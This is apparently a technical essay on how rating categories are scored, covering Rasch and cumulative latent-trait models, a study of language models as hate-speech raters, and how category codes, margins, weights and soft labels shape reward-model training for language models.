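Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied the many-facet model to both kinds of rater. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments on ten items. The first nine items have five options each and range from sentiment and respect, through insult, humiliation and dehumanisation, to calls for violence and genocide. The last item asks whether the comment is hate speech and has three options. A higher θ means a more hateful comment, and a more severe rater is less inclined to see a comment as hateful.

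The people who built the corpus had found that human raters' thresholds did not work well on all the items, and they merged categories to improve the scale:

| Items | Categories after merging | Most points an item can add to the total |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Respect | 5 | 4 |
| Insult, Attack/Defend | 4 | 3 |
| Humiliate | 3 | 2 |
| Status, Dehumanize, Violence, Genocide, Hate Speech | 2 | 1 |

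Merging response options also reweighted the items. Violence and genocide could contribute 8 of the 38 possible points (21%) before merging, but only 2 of 21 (about 10%) afterwards. Since the Rasch score depends on the total, the choice of which options to merge more than halved the influence of the two gravest items.

Sachdeva and Boudol then had nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, rate 5,990 of the comments with all the original options. The models' thresholds were in order for Sentiment, Respect, Humiliate and Attack/Defend. Insult and Status each had one step out of order, and Dehumanize, Violence and Genocide showed no general order.

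The models still agreed with one another on some of the disordered items. On a smaller set of 70 comments, Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance) for Violence was 0.758 among the models and 0.697 among people. Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that agreement alone can't establish that a rating scale works. They are right, but the argument of Adams and colleagues suggests a fairly harmless explanation for the disorder. Few comments call for violence to a moderate degree, so models that mostly choose the end options will agree well and rarely use the middle ones. The Genocide item is more worrying because the models' alpha was only 0.547, below the 0.640 among people.

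When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the model to the language models' ratings alone, merging response categories as they had for the human ratings, the resulting scores ranked the 5,990 comments much as the human scores did (Spearman correlation 0.916). The two scales differed most at the top, where a comment had to be more severe before the language models endorsed the gravest items. About 88% of each group rated one comment about violence against disabled people as violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of the models rated it as genocidal.

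The correlation is good evidence that the language models and people order these comments similarly, but it provides little evidence about category scores. Both scales use the same merged categories and equal steps, so they would share any distortion those choices cause.

Sachdeva and Boudol also placed the AI models on the human scale to compare severities. All nine had lower severity than the median person, which in the Rasch model means they flagged hatefulness more readily. GPT-5.4 had a severity of −0.18 and Llama 3.3 70B had −1.27. For the same comment and item, this difference gives Llama about three times the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring categories.

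But a model's overall severity did not fully predict its ratings, which departed significantly from the prediction in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and item. All nine language models applied the general label "hate speech" more freely than expected, and most rated dehumanisation, violence and genocide more strictly. Reversing the question order made four of the models significantly more severe. For GPT-OSS 120B, it cut the odds of choosing the more hateful category by a factor of 1.84.

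Severity also varied with the group a comment was about, and the variation was significant in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily than expected. If a rater's severity depends on the subject, subtracting one number per rater leaves a bias between outputs on different subjects. An analyst can add a term for each subject, as Sachdeva and Boudol did, but then two outputs with the same raters and the same total can have different θ.

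## What does latent scoring still leave to choice?

Latent-trait models are fitted without the analyst's numeric codes. But comparing systems by their average θ depends on the distances between values of θ, and the ratings alone don't determine those distances.

### Stretching the latent scale

Any fitted model can be rewritten by replacing each latent score θ with ω = g(θ), where g is an increasing function, and each response probability F(θ) with F(g⁻¹(ω)). Every output keeps the same chance of each rating, so the two versions fit any data equally well, and collecting more ratings can't help choose between them.

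Lord (1975), in *The ‘ability’ scale in item characteristic curve theory*, made practical use of this freedom. In six sets of test data, the harder questions also tended to have higher discriminations, and he removed the correlation by transforming the ability scale. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, gives the new scale as proportional to

−0.27 + 1.1694θ + 0.2252θ² + 0.0286θ³.

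On this scale, the step from θ = 1 to θ = 2 is nearly three times as large as the step from −2 to −1. Lord saw no firm reason to prefer either scale for measuring ability.

In practice, analysts settle this by assuming a shape for the noise. With normal noise, system A's ratings gave a "fair" interval 1.64 wide and a "good" interval 1.59 wide. With logistic noise, the same ratings make "fair" 2.75 wide and "good" 3.14 wide. Both versions reproduce A's ratings perfectly, but "fair" is the wider interval under normal noise and "good" is the wider one under logistic noise.

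### Letting the two spreads differ

The cumulative model fitted to A and B earlier gave both systems the same spread. A more flexible version gives each system its own mean μ and standard deviation σ:

P(rating above boundary k) = Φ((μ − τₖ)/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) calls this the heteroskedastic ordered probit model. With A again at 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the thresholds are the ones found earlier. B's shares show where each threshold lies in B's own distribution, measured in standard deviations from B's mean.

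| Boundary | A's share below | Threshold τₖ | B's share below | Position in B's distribution, zₖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very poor / poor | 0.02 | −2.05 | 0.18 | −0.92 |
| poor / fair | 0.12 | −1.17 | 0.30 | −0.52 |
| fair / good | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| good / excellent | 0.98 | 2.05 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

If the model is right, τₖ = μ + σzₖ at every boundary, so the four pairs should lie on a straight line, and they nearly do. The best-fitting line gives B a mean of about 0.38 and a standard deviation of about 2.8. With those values, the model predicts 19 "very poor" ratings for B, 10 "poor", 23 "fair", 21 "good" and 27 "excellent". The actual counts are 18, 12, 22, 20 and 28.

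So B leads on θ by 0.38. Now stretch the bottom of the scale, as Bond and Lang did with happiness, by measuring quality as −exp(−cθ) with a positive c. The average of −exp(−cθ) over a normal distribution is −exp(−cμ + c²σ²/2), which gives

- A: −exp(0.5c²)
- B: −exp(−0.38c + 3.82c²)

A leads when 3.82c − 0.38 exceeds 0.5c, that is, when c is above about 0.11. At c = 0.2, for example, A's average is −1.02 and B's is −1.08.

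With a c of 0.11, the stretch is fairly mild within the range of the thresholds, where one unit of θ at the lowest threshold counts for about 1.6 times as much as one unit at the highest. But B's distribution extends well beyond the thresholds, and one unit at two standard deviations below its mean counts for about 3.6 times as much as one unit at two standard deviations above.

Much of the reversal therefore depends on outputs in the two end categories, about which the ratings provide very little information. Under the fitted model, B's "very poor" outputs have an average θ of −3.6, while A's average −2.4. No rater judged B's worst outputs to be worse than A's, and the difference comes from extending two normal curves past the lowest threshold.

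With equal spreads, the two systems' c² terms cancel, so no value of c can change the order. No other increasing transformation can change it either, because cumulative distributions that differ only by a shift never cross. Bond and Lang conclude that standard parametric models can't identify which group has the higher average unless the variances are exactly equal.

That makes the equal-spread model's result look more reliable than it is. The fitted shares already showed that the model fits A and B poorly, and Pearson's chi-squared measures how poorly. For each category, it divides the squared difference between the actual and fitted counts by the fitted count, then adds up the results. With equal spreads, the total for A and B is about 52, compared with an average of about 3 if the model were correct. With unequal spreads, it is below 1, compared with an average of about 2. *Tree-Structured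 Scale Effects in Binary and Ordinal Regression* (2019) recommends modelling the unequal spreads explicitly.

The check gives good reason to drop the assumption of equal spreads. It can't help choose between θ and −exp(−cθ), because both predict the same counts. It also assumes that raters apply the same thresholds to both systems, which is reasonable if the same people rate both without knowing which system wrote what, but doubtful if each system has its own raters.

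Comparing medians avoids having to choose a transformation, because an increasing transformation can't change which of two medians is higher. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) recommends median comparisons for survey data for this reason. B's latent median is 0.38 and A's is 0, so B's median stays higher under any increasing transformation. But both medians fall inside "fair", and their positions within that category depend on the assumption that the latent scores are normally distributed. The median also doesn't reflect how bad the failures are. A tenth of A's outputs fall below −1.28, while a tenth of B's fall below about −3.2.

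### Are latent scores interval measurements?

Supporters of Rasch models would object that θ isn't just one scale among many. They base this on the theory of additive conjoint measurement, which Perline, Wright and Wainer connect to the Rasch model in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*.

Conjoint measurement scores outputs using trade-offs between outputs and raters, because combining two answers doesn't add their quality the way combining two objects adds their weight. Suppose that replacing output a with the better output b raises the chance of acceptance by as much as replacing a strict rater with a more lenient one. If that change of rater also has the same effect as replacing output c with d, then the step from a to b equals the step from c to d. When all such comparisons agree, outputs and raters have scores that add, and only the zero point and unit are left to choose.

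Ballou uses this to answer the argument from transformations. An arbitrary transformation g(θ) fits the acceptance rates equally well, but the new scores no longer show which changes of output offset the same change of rater, so we can't transform the scale arbitrarily if we want to keep that information.

The theory also makes a testable prediction, called double cancellation. In this invented example, three raters each accept or reject three outputs many times:

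| Output | Strict rater accepts | Middle rater accepts | Lenient rater accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| V | 25% | 45% | 70% |
| W | 60% | 65% | 85% |

All the raters agree that W is best and U worst, and their order of leniency is the same for every output. The middle rater accepts U more often than the strict rater accepts V (30% against 25%), so the step from strict to middle is larger than the step from U to V. The lenient rater accepts V more often than the middle rater accepts W (70% against 65%), so the step from middle to lenient is larger than the step from V to W. If rater and output effects were additive, the lenient rater would accept U at least as often as the strict rater accepts W. But the lenient rater accepts U 50% of the time and the strict rater accepts W 60% of the time, so no additive scores can describe these raters, even though their orderings are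 consistent.

Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, complains that psychometricians almost never test whether attributes are quantities. They assume it, and when a model fits badly they blame the questions or the number of dimensions. A good fit doesn't show that an attribute is a quantity, because attitude data he had produced from a merely ordinal structure fitted a scaling model almost perfectly.

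He also asks where the distances come from. Without random error, a correct answer would show only that someone's ability is at least as high as the question's difficulty, which is a fact about order. All the information about distance comes from the assumed shape of the error. For example, which of A's "fair" and "good" intervals is wider depends on whether the noise is assumed to be normal or logistic.

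Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) reply in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation. A latent-trait model combines the claim that the attribute is a quantity with claims about the curve's shape and the number of dimensions, and researchers often reject the combination after testing it against data. They add that a quantity can be real without satisfying double cancellation. For example, one question may be harder than another for very able people, perhaps because they suspect a trick, but easier for everyone else. Both questions would still give information about ability.

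Michell answers that researchers who trust the other assumptions could test this one, but they never treat it as the one that might be wrong. He seems to be right. Borsboom and Mellenbergh are also right that failing a cancellation test doesn't show there is nothing to measure. But failing the test does remove the main reason for treating θ as the one correct interval scale.

The tests are hard to run in practice. Perline and colleagues analysed nine yes-or-no facts about 490 people released on parole, such as whether they had recently held a job. A program that searched for the increasing transformation that made the data most nearly additive gave almost the same scores as the Rasch model, with correlations of 0.997 for people and 0.985 for items. The correlation for people is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares eight groups formed by total score, which both methods would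 almost certainly put in the same order. The overall fit was good, but six of the nine items changed in difficulty between score groups, which violates the Rasch model.

Newer methods allow for sampling error. In *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, Domingue (2014) improved a Bayesian method that imposes the conjoint axioms on the estimated probabilities. In simulations reported in *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, a related check often missed violations with 250 respondents but worked quite consistently with 1,000. For AI ratings, outputs take the place of respondents, and each output would need ratings from several of the same raters. The 200 ratings of A and B can't be tested this way because they don't record who rated what.

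Even if the ratings did pass, that wouldn't settle how to average them, as Ballou's factory example shows. Thirty workers rotate among thirty machines, and a measurement theorist finds scores for workers and machines that satisfy the conjoint conditions. An engineer then discovers that output is the share of time the worker is working times the share of time the machine is running. The theorist's score for a worker is the logarithm of the engineer's. Workers who work 25%, 50% and 100% of the time are evenly spaced on the theorist's scale, but on the engineer's scale the second gap is twice the first.

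Both scales are interval scales, but they measure different things, and a firm that pays for output would want the engineer's scale. Similarly, a Rasch model that fit perfectly would measure the quality of an AI output by how much rater severity that quality offsets, so a developer who cares about the harm from bad answers may need a different scale.

### Turning latent scores back into ratings

Few readers know what a θ of 0.38 means, so analysts often convert latent scores to the original rating scale. They multiply each category's code by its probability at that θ and add up the results. This can be written with the gaps gₖ from the identity for coded means:

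expected rating = c₁ + g₁P₁ + g₂P₂ + g₃P₃ + g₄P₄,

where Pₖ is the model's probability of a rating above boundary k. The scores that Ahn reports are expected ratings of this kind. Every Pₖ rises with θ, which is why the conversion never reorders individual outputs, but it can reorder the averages of two systems.

Suppose system D produces two outputs, both with θ = 1, and system E produces one with θ = 0 and one with θ = 2.2. The raters have a discrimination of 1 and logistic thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

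| Average over two outputs | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Expected rating, codes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.74 | 3.71 |
| Expected rating, codes 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 4.12 | 4.14 |

E scores higher than D on θ, but D has the higher expected rating under the usual codes of 1 to 5. The expected rating flattens near the top of that scale, so E's better output gains only 0.68 over D's outputs, while its worse one loses 0.74. If "excellent" is coded as 6 instead of 5, E leads again. An analyst can therefore fit a model without using the codes and still get a ranking that depends on them, by converting θ to expected ratings at the end.

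The conversion also depends on which raters' thresholds are used. Thresholds from severe raters would give lower expected ratings for the same θ, and the curve would flatten in a different place. School tests have a similar problem. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) describes a test-taker who got 60.0% of the questions right but was only 39.1% of the way along the trait scale, and shows that the relation between score and trait position depends on how difficulty is distributed over the questions.

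### One score for several qualities

All the models so far give each output a single θ, but a good fit doesn't show that θ measures a single quality. *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales* (2024) gives the example of a test with one mathematics question and one reading question. A model with one θ can reproduce all four patterns of right and wrong answers perfectly, but its θ mixes two abilities and has no useful meaning.

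Ratings of AI outputs mix qualities too. Suppose seven of ten raters judging "overall quality" care only about style, the other three care only about accuracy, and the two qualities are unrelated across the outputs. The seven raters' ratings rise and fall together, so a graded response model with one θ will mostly measure style. The other three raters' ratings have little to do with this θ, so their estimated discriminations will be close to zero. The model can't distinguish them from people who click at random, and a wrong but well-written answer gets a high score.

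A coded mean would give the accuracy raters 30% of the weight because they are three of the ten raters. A model with two latent dimensions could estimate style and accuracy separately, but someone would still have to decide how much accuracy a better style is worth. That decision depends on what the system is for, and it can't be settled by scoring the categories "poor" and "good", however well the scores fit the ratings.

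Fitting a separate model for each criterion, as Ahn does, avoids some of the mixing when the rating form separates the criteria. It doesn't help when raters understand the same criterion differently, and combining the criteria into an overall score still requires weights. Ballou quotes the psychometrician Yen on the same difficulty in schools, where a child learns the names of letters one day and their sounds another. Yen concluded that there is no single right scale, but that test users can choose the best one for a particular application.

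### What an analyst has to defend

The methods differ less in how much they assume than in where the assumptions sit.

| Method | What the analyst must justify | Leader between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Coded mean | the gaps between codes | B with codes 1 to 5, A if "very poor" is 0 |
| Cumulative model, equal spreads | the shape of the noise, and distributions that never cross | B, but the fit is poor |
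| Cumulative model, unequal spreads | normal distributions, shared thresholds, and averaging θ rather than a transformation of it | B on θ, A on −exp(−cθ) if c is above 0.11 |
| Rasch-family model | equal steps between categories | B, but the fit is poor |

The latent-trait models also assume a single dimension, and those that adjust for raters assume that a rater's severity or discrimination stays the same from one output to the next. Enough ratings can show that many of these assumptions are wrong, as the fitted counts did for equal spreads. This is an advantage over a coded mean, which makes no predictions to check against the ratings.

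Ratings can't show how much worse a "very poor" answer is than a "poor" one for the people who will use the system, so the analyst has to judge this. When the analyst averages numeric codes, readers can see the judgement in the list of codes and object to it. Averaging the latent score θ hides it in the decision not to transform the scale. An analyst can show how much that decision matters by also averaging −exp(−cθ) and reporting the smallest c that changes the winner.

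## Where do category numbers enter reward-model training?

The numbers assigned to rating categories are usually set in a reward model's loss function or data-preparation script, where few people look, yet they affect every score the model later gives. Not all methods of training on human ratings need these numbers, but some depend on them heavily.

### Regression on ratings

The most direct method is regression. A developer codes the categories and trains the reward model to predict the code of each rating, usually by minimising the squared error. If an answer has many ratings with codes c, and the model gives it the score r, then

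average of (c − r)² = variance of c + (coded mean − r)².

The variance doesn't depend on r, so the best score is the coded mean.

Suppose A and B from the running example were two responses to one request, each with its 100 ratings. A regression model that fitted the ratings perfectly would give each response its mean coded rating as a reward, 3.20 for A and 3.28 for B. If the developer coded "very poor" as 0, the rewards would be 3.18 and 3.10. Their order would reverse, and later training would favour answers like A instead of answers like B.

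In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA trained regression models of this kind with helpfulness coded from 0 to 4, where 3 means mostly helpful and 4 means perfectly helpful. They like that the predictions usually stay in this range, because a developer can then discard every answer below a fixed score.

Ratings can also help train a reward model without being coded as numbers. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes Apple's method. For truthfulness, for example, graders marked each response as having a major issue, a minor issue or no issue. The reward model has an extra output that predicts the probability of each category, and that output's loss depends only on the probability it gave to the grader's choice. Training on the grades improves the model's internal representation of the text, while a separate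 output, trained on preferences, supplies the reward. The developer still has to choose how much weight the grades get in the total loss.

### Turning ratings into pairs

If a rater gives one response a 4 and another a 2, the developer can record a preference pair in which the first response is preferred. Any recoding of the ratings that preserves their order produces the same pair. If she gives both responses the same rating, there is no preference pair to record.

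The numeric codes matter again when the developer averages each response's ratings before comparing responses. For A and B, the codes would determine which response counts as preferred. The resulting pair doesn't record how close the means were, so standard training treats it like a pair on which every rater agreed. The codes also matter when ratings are averaged over criteria, because they determine whether a 5 and a 1 beat two 3s.

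A developer can avoid this by making a pair from each rater's own ratings and keeping all the pairs. If the pairs for A and B split in the same proportions as the random pairings counted earlier, with 4,392 wins for B and 3,564 for A, the Bradley-Terry model with ties dropped would put B ahead by log(4,392/3,564), or about 0.21. The result would be the same for any numeric codes that preserve the categories' order.

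Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that Bradley-Terry models performed rather poorly when trained on pairs made from ratings. They suspect that people who rate responses one at a time aren't thinking about how the responses compare. Two responses can both deserve a 3 even though one is better. When they collected direct comparisons of the same responses, raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

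Wang and colleagues also averaged numeric codes for these direct comparisons. Three to five raters scored each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no 0. The researchers averaged the three most similar scores for each pair and rounded the result to the nearest whole number. They dropped pairs whose three scores spanned more than two points or whose rounded average was 0.

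These rules drop any pair whose three raters disagree about which response is better, so the numeric codes can't reverse the raters' preference in the pairs that remain. The codes do affect the recorded strength of that preference. Two ratings of "slightly better" (1) and one of "much better" (3) average 1.67, which rounds to 2, or "better", though none of the three raters chose it. If "much better" were coded as 2.4, the average would be 1.47 and the pair would be recorded as "slightly better".

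### What binary preferences leave out

Standard Bradley-Terry training uses only which response won, so it needs no category codes. It can still learn the size of reward differences from how often raters disagree. If 75% of raters prefer one response to another, the best-fitting reward difference is log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10.

That distance comes from an assumption about noise, much like the distances on a latent scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from a more general model in which rewards are uncertain. The derivation assumes, among other things, a logistic distribution with a scale of 1.

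When a reward model is trained on binary preferences, the reward difference between two responses reflects how strongly raters agree, not how much the choice matters. Suppose two responses are identical except that one has a spelling mistake, and 95% of raters prefer the clean one. In another pair, 95% prefer a safe answer to one that gives a dangerous dose of a medicine. The target reward difference is the same in both pairs, about 2.94. If the raters had also said how much better the preferred response was, the developer could distinguish the two cases.

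Some developers collect this information but use only part of it. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Meta collected four levels of preference for its Llama 3 models, but treated the top two as the same and discarded pairs at the other two. This needs no codes either, though Meta still had to decide which levels to merge and which to discard.

### Margins, weights and soft labels

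Developers have tried three changes to the Bradley-Terry loss to account for the strength of a preference. Let d be the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and let σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)).

- A margin m makes the loss −log σ(d − m), so the preferred response has to lead by m more to get the same loss as before.
- A weight w makes the loss −w log σ(d), which has the same effect as including the pair w times.
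- A soft label p makes the loss −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d), as if a share p of raters had preferred one response and the rest the other.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an earlier family of models, introduced the margin. Wang and colleagues introduced the weights, and Gunter and colleagues used the soft labels. In each case, people chose the numbers:

| How much better the preferred response is | Margin (Llama 2) | Weight (HelpSteer2-Preference) | Soft label (Apple) | Reward difference the soft label aims for |
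|---|---|---|---|---|
| significantly or much better | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| better | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| negligibly better | 0 | not offered | 0.65 | 0.62 |

(Meta also tried smaller margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.)

The last column follows from the slope of the loss, σ(d) − p, which is zero when d = log(p/(1 − p)). A larger d increases the loss again, so soft labels set a target difference for each level of preference. The targets are unevenly spaced and sensitive to small changes in labels near 1. Raising the top label from 0.95 to 0.99 moves its target from 2.94 to 4.60, while raising the bottom label by 0.04 moves its target only from 0.62 to 0.80.

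*GRAM* (2025) analyzes label smoothing, a related technique that gives every pair the same soft label, and shows that its loss equals the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty proportional to the reward difference d. With Apple's labels, the penalty is 0.05d for "significantly better" and 0.35d for "negligibly better", so training keeps the two rewards closer together when the preference is weak.

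When everyone agrees, a margin sets no target value for the reward difference d, because the loss keeps falling as d grows. The margin changes how strongly a pair affects training. At d = 1, a margin of 3 raises the loss from 0.31 to 2.13 and steepens its slope from −0.27 to −0.88, so the pair has over three times as much influence on the next update.

When raters disagree, the three methods can give very different rewards. Suppose three of four raters call response X significantly better than Y, and the fourth calls Y significantly better than X. If the developer keeps all four judgments, the best-fitting difference in X's favour is:

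| Loss | Best-fitting reward difference |
|---|---|
| ordinary Bradley-Terry | 1.10 |
| weight of 3 | 1.10 |
| soft label of 0.95 | 0.97 |
| margin of 1 | 1.78 |
| margin of 3 | 3.70 |

With a margin of 3, the reward difference no longer corresponds to how often raters prefer X. Putting the difference of 3.70 into the Bradley-Terry formula gives 98%, but only 75% of the raters prefer X.

The weight makes no difference here because all four raters reported the same strength, but it matters when the strengths differ. If two raters find X slightly better and a third finds Y much better, ordinary training puts X ahead by log 2, or 0.69. With weights of 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", Y leads by log(3/2), or 0.41. If the second weight were 1.5 instead of 3, X would still lead. These weights function as category codes, and changing them can change the winner even when the levels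 stay in the same order.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that none of these losses comes from a model of how people choose a level, and that developers must choose the numbers again whenever the levels change. They propose learning thresholds from the data instead.

Experiments haven't established which numbers, or which of the three methods, work best. *Llama 2* reports that the margin improved accuracy on helpfulness, especially for clearly different responses. According to Lambert, Meta dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had diminished with scale. Gunter and colleagues found that soft labels worked better than a margin, but give no figures. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), however, reports that for ambiguous pairs, soft labels didn't help to separate similar responses and a margin helped slightly. *Skywork-Reward*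 (2024) compared several losses and found that the ordinary one gave the best balance across its test categories. These teams used different data and models, so the disagreement may have little to do with the losses.

### Comparing regression with Bradley-Terry training

Wang and colleagues ran a fairer comparison because they had both ratings and preferences for the same requests and responses. They trained each reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using 6,766 preference pairs for the Bradley-Terry models. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better response a higher score across 2,985 pairs where the better response is known.

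| Reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margins | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with weights | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then Bradley-Terry with weights | 93.7 |

"HelpSteer2-Preference: Complementing Ratings with Preferences" found that regression and Bradley-Terry training do about equally well if Bradley-Terry training accounts for the strength of preferences. Extrapolating from the regression model to a model that combined both methods raised the best RewardBench score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024.

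The combined model's lead is good evidence that ratings and preferences contain somewhat different information. The evidence about preference strength is weaker. Each score has a standard error of roughly half a point with this many test pairs, so the 0.3-point difference between regression and weighted Bradley-Terry training means little, and even the 1.2-point gain from weights isn't conclusive. The weights also didn't clearly help when the team applied the same three losses directly to a language model, without a separate reward model. The resulting models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a test of chat models, each with a margin of error of nearly 3 points.

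The experiment also used only one set of codes for the ratings and one for the preferences, so it can't show how much the results depend on either.

The RewardBench record is old, and researchers have since built harder benchmarks, but the basic reward-model designs are still in use. In a 2026 book, Lambert still describes the Bradley-Terry reward model as the most common kind and says that the many modified losses haven't led to a single best practice. In its 2025 report, which shares the title *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* with its first, Apple still trains its reward model on preferences with separate grades for each response. It uses that model for general requests but rewards answers to mathematical problems by checking them against rules, so no human rating category enters the reward for those problems.

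### When would a soft label be right?

Liu and colleagues give the numbers in soft labels a definite meaning. They code each answer option as a number Z between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the first response is better and 0 that the second is. Their one assumption is

average of Z over raters = P(the first response is preferred),

for every pair of responses, where P refers to the whole population of people who might judge them. They call this unbiasedness. With only two options, coded 0 and 1, it is the usual assumption behind binary training.

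For example, suppose 80% of people prefer the first response, and the options "worse", "same" and "better" have codes 0, 0.5 and 1. The condition holds if 60% of raters say "better" and 40% say "same", because the average code is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the developer then changes the code for "same" to 0.6 and raters keep answering the same way, the average becomes 0.84 and the condition fails. So once raters have settled on how they use the options, the developer can't change the codes arbitrarily and still meet the condition.

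The condition also limits the lowest and highest codes. Apple's labels run from 0.05 to 0.95, so their average can't match 99% agreement on a pair.

The condition is demanding for intermediate options. Suppose that out of ten raters, four call the first response better, four call it slightly better and two call the second response slightly better. If "better" is coded as 1 for the first response, and "slightly better" as 0.75 for the first response and 0.25 for the second, the average is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.75. But eight of the ten raters, a share of 0.8, prefer the first response. The two numbers agree only if the raters with slight preferences would change sides a quarter of the time when asked for a simple choice. If slight preferences are small but firm, as with the spelling mistake, 0.75 is too low an estimate of the share who would choose the first response.

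Liu and colleagues suggest instead telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. This gives the code a meaning, but it requires raters to predict other people's opinions instead of reporting their own, and a rater with unusual needs may not know how unusual those needs are. The codes would also no longer measure how much better a response is. Raters often disagree, so a developer could check the codes by asking several people about each pair. Apple's 2025 report found different preferences for about 20–30% of sampled pairs.

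Liu and colleagues prove that, if the condition holds, replacing binary answer options with finer ones can't increase a standard measure of how easily a model overfits. They also tested this with two small language models. They used a large reward model to set the "true" probability for each pair, then drew labels at random so that the condition held. The models scored 81.0% and 85.8% on RewardBench when trained on five options, coded 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, compared with 76.7% and 82.4% when trained on binary labels.

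This is good evidence that finer labels help when they are unbiased, but it doesn't show that people's labels are unbiased. The simulated raters adapted their choices to the codes, which real raters don't see. If the true probability was 0.7, for example, the simulated raters chose "slightly better", coded 0.8, two-thirds of the time and the option coded 0.5 otherwise, which averages 0.7. If the developer had coded "slightly better" as 0.75, they would have chosen it more often to keep the same average.

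### Why the spacing of rewards matters later

RewardBench and similar tests check only which of two responses gets the higher reward. A reward model that gives three responses 1, 2 and 3 therefore gets the same accuracy as one that gives them 1, 2 and 5, but language models trained on these two sets of rewards can turn out quite differently.

Developers usually train the language model to maximise

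average reward − β × KL,

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it started with, and β sets the penalty for moving. Liu and colleagues give the solution for each request:

new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × exp(reward/β).

Suppose the three responses start out equally likely and β is 1.

| Rewards | Worst response | Middle response | Best response |
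|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 1, 2, 5 | 1.7% | 4.7% | 93.6% |

The best response has a probability of 67% in one case and 94% in the other, although the order of the rewards is the same. With only two responses, Apple's soft labels would become the language model's probabilities of giving the preferred response. If the reward model reached its target for "significantly better", the language model would give the preferred response 95% of the time, and with a label of 0.99 it would do so 99% of the time.

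Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, and multiplying every reward by 2 has the same effect as halving β. A developer can therefore raise β to correct for rewards that are too spread out overall. This is useful because Bradley-Terry rewards have no fixed range. On RewardBench, the best model from Wang and colleagues gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7. But changing β can't change the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, so it can't turn rewards of 1, 2 and 5 into 1, 2 and 3.

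With a very small β, the formula favours the best response so strongly that spacing hardly matters. Wang and colleagues used 0.01 in their most successful run, where a reward difference of 0.05 multiplies the odds by 148. But training usually stops well before it reaches this solution, and the spacing affects the steps on the way. In the leave-one-out method, which both Apple and NVIDIA used, training makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average reward of the other responses sampled for the same request, and less likely if it is below. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the middle response is at the average of the other two, so training makes it neither more nor less likely. With rewards of 1, 2 and 5, it is 1 below their average, so training makes it less likely.

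Average reward also determines how much risk the language model should take. If the rewards came from regression, the number assigned to "very poor" could determine whether the model learned to answer steadily like A or erratically like B, and therefore how often it failed badly.

Other training methods use only the order of the rewards. *Llama 2* reports that Meta relied on rejection sampling for the early versions of its chat model. The language model wrote several answers to each request, and Meta trained it on the one to which the reward model gave the highest reward. The same answer is chosen whether the rewards are 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 5. The category codes can still matter if they change the order of the rewards, as they can with regression, but the sizes of the gaps between the rewards have no effect beyond that.

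## Does learning the category boundaries improve reward models?

Afsharrad and colleagues propose replacing hand-picked margins, weights and soft labels with thresholds learned along with the rewards during training. Their method is the cumulative model, except that the latent score is the difference between two rewards.

### Preference levels as intervals

Suppose raters compare two responses on seven levels, from −3 (the second is much better) through 0 (about the same) to 3 (the first is much better). Let d be the reward of the first response minus the reward of the second. Six thresholds divide the line on which d lies into seven intervals, one for each level, and

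P(rating above the boundary with threshold τ) = σ(d − τ),

where σ is the logistic function. The probability of a level is the difference between two of these values. Take invented thresholds of −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and a reward model that puts the first response ahead by 2:

| Rating of the first response | Interval for d | Probability when d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| much better | above 3 | 26.9% |
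| better | 1.5 to 3 | 35.4% |
| slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 19.5% |
| about the same | −0.5 to 0.5 | 10.7% |
| worse, to any degree | below −0.5 | 7.6% |

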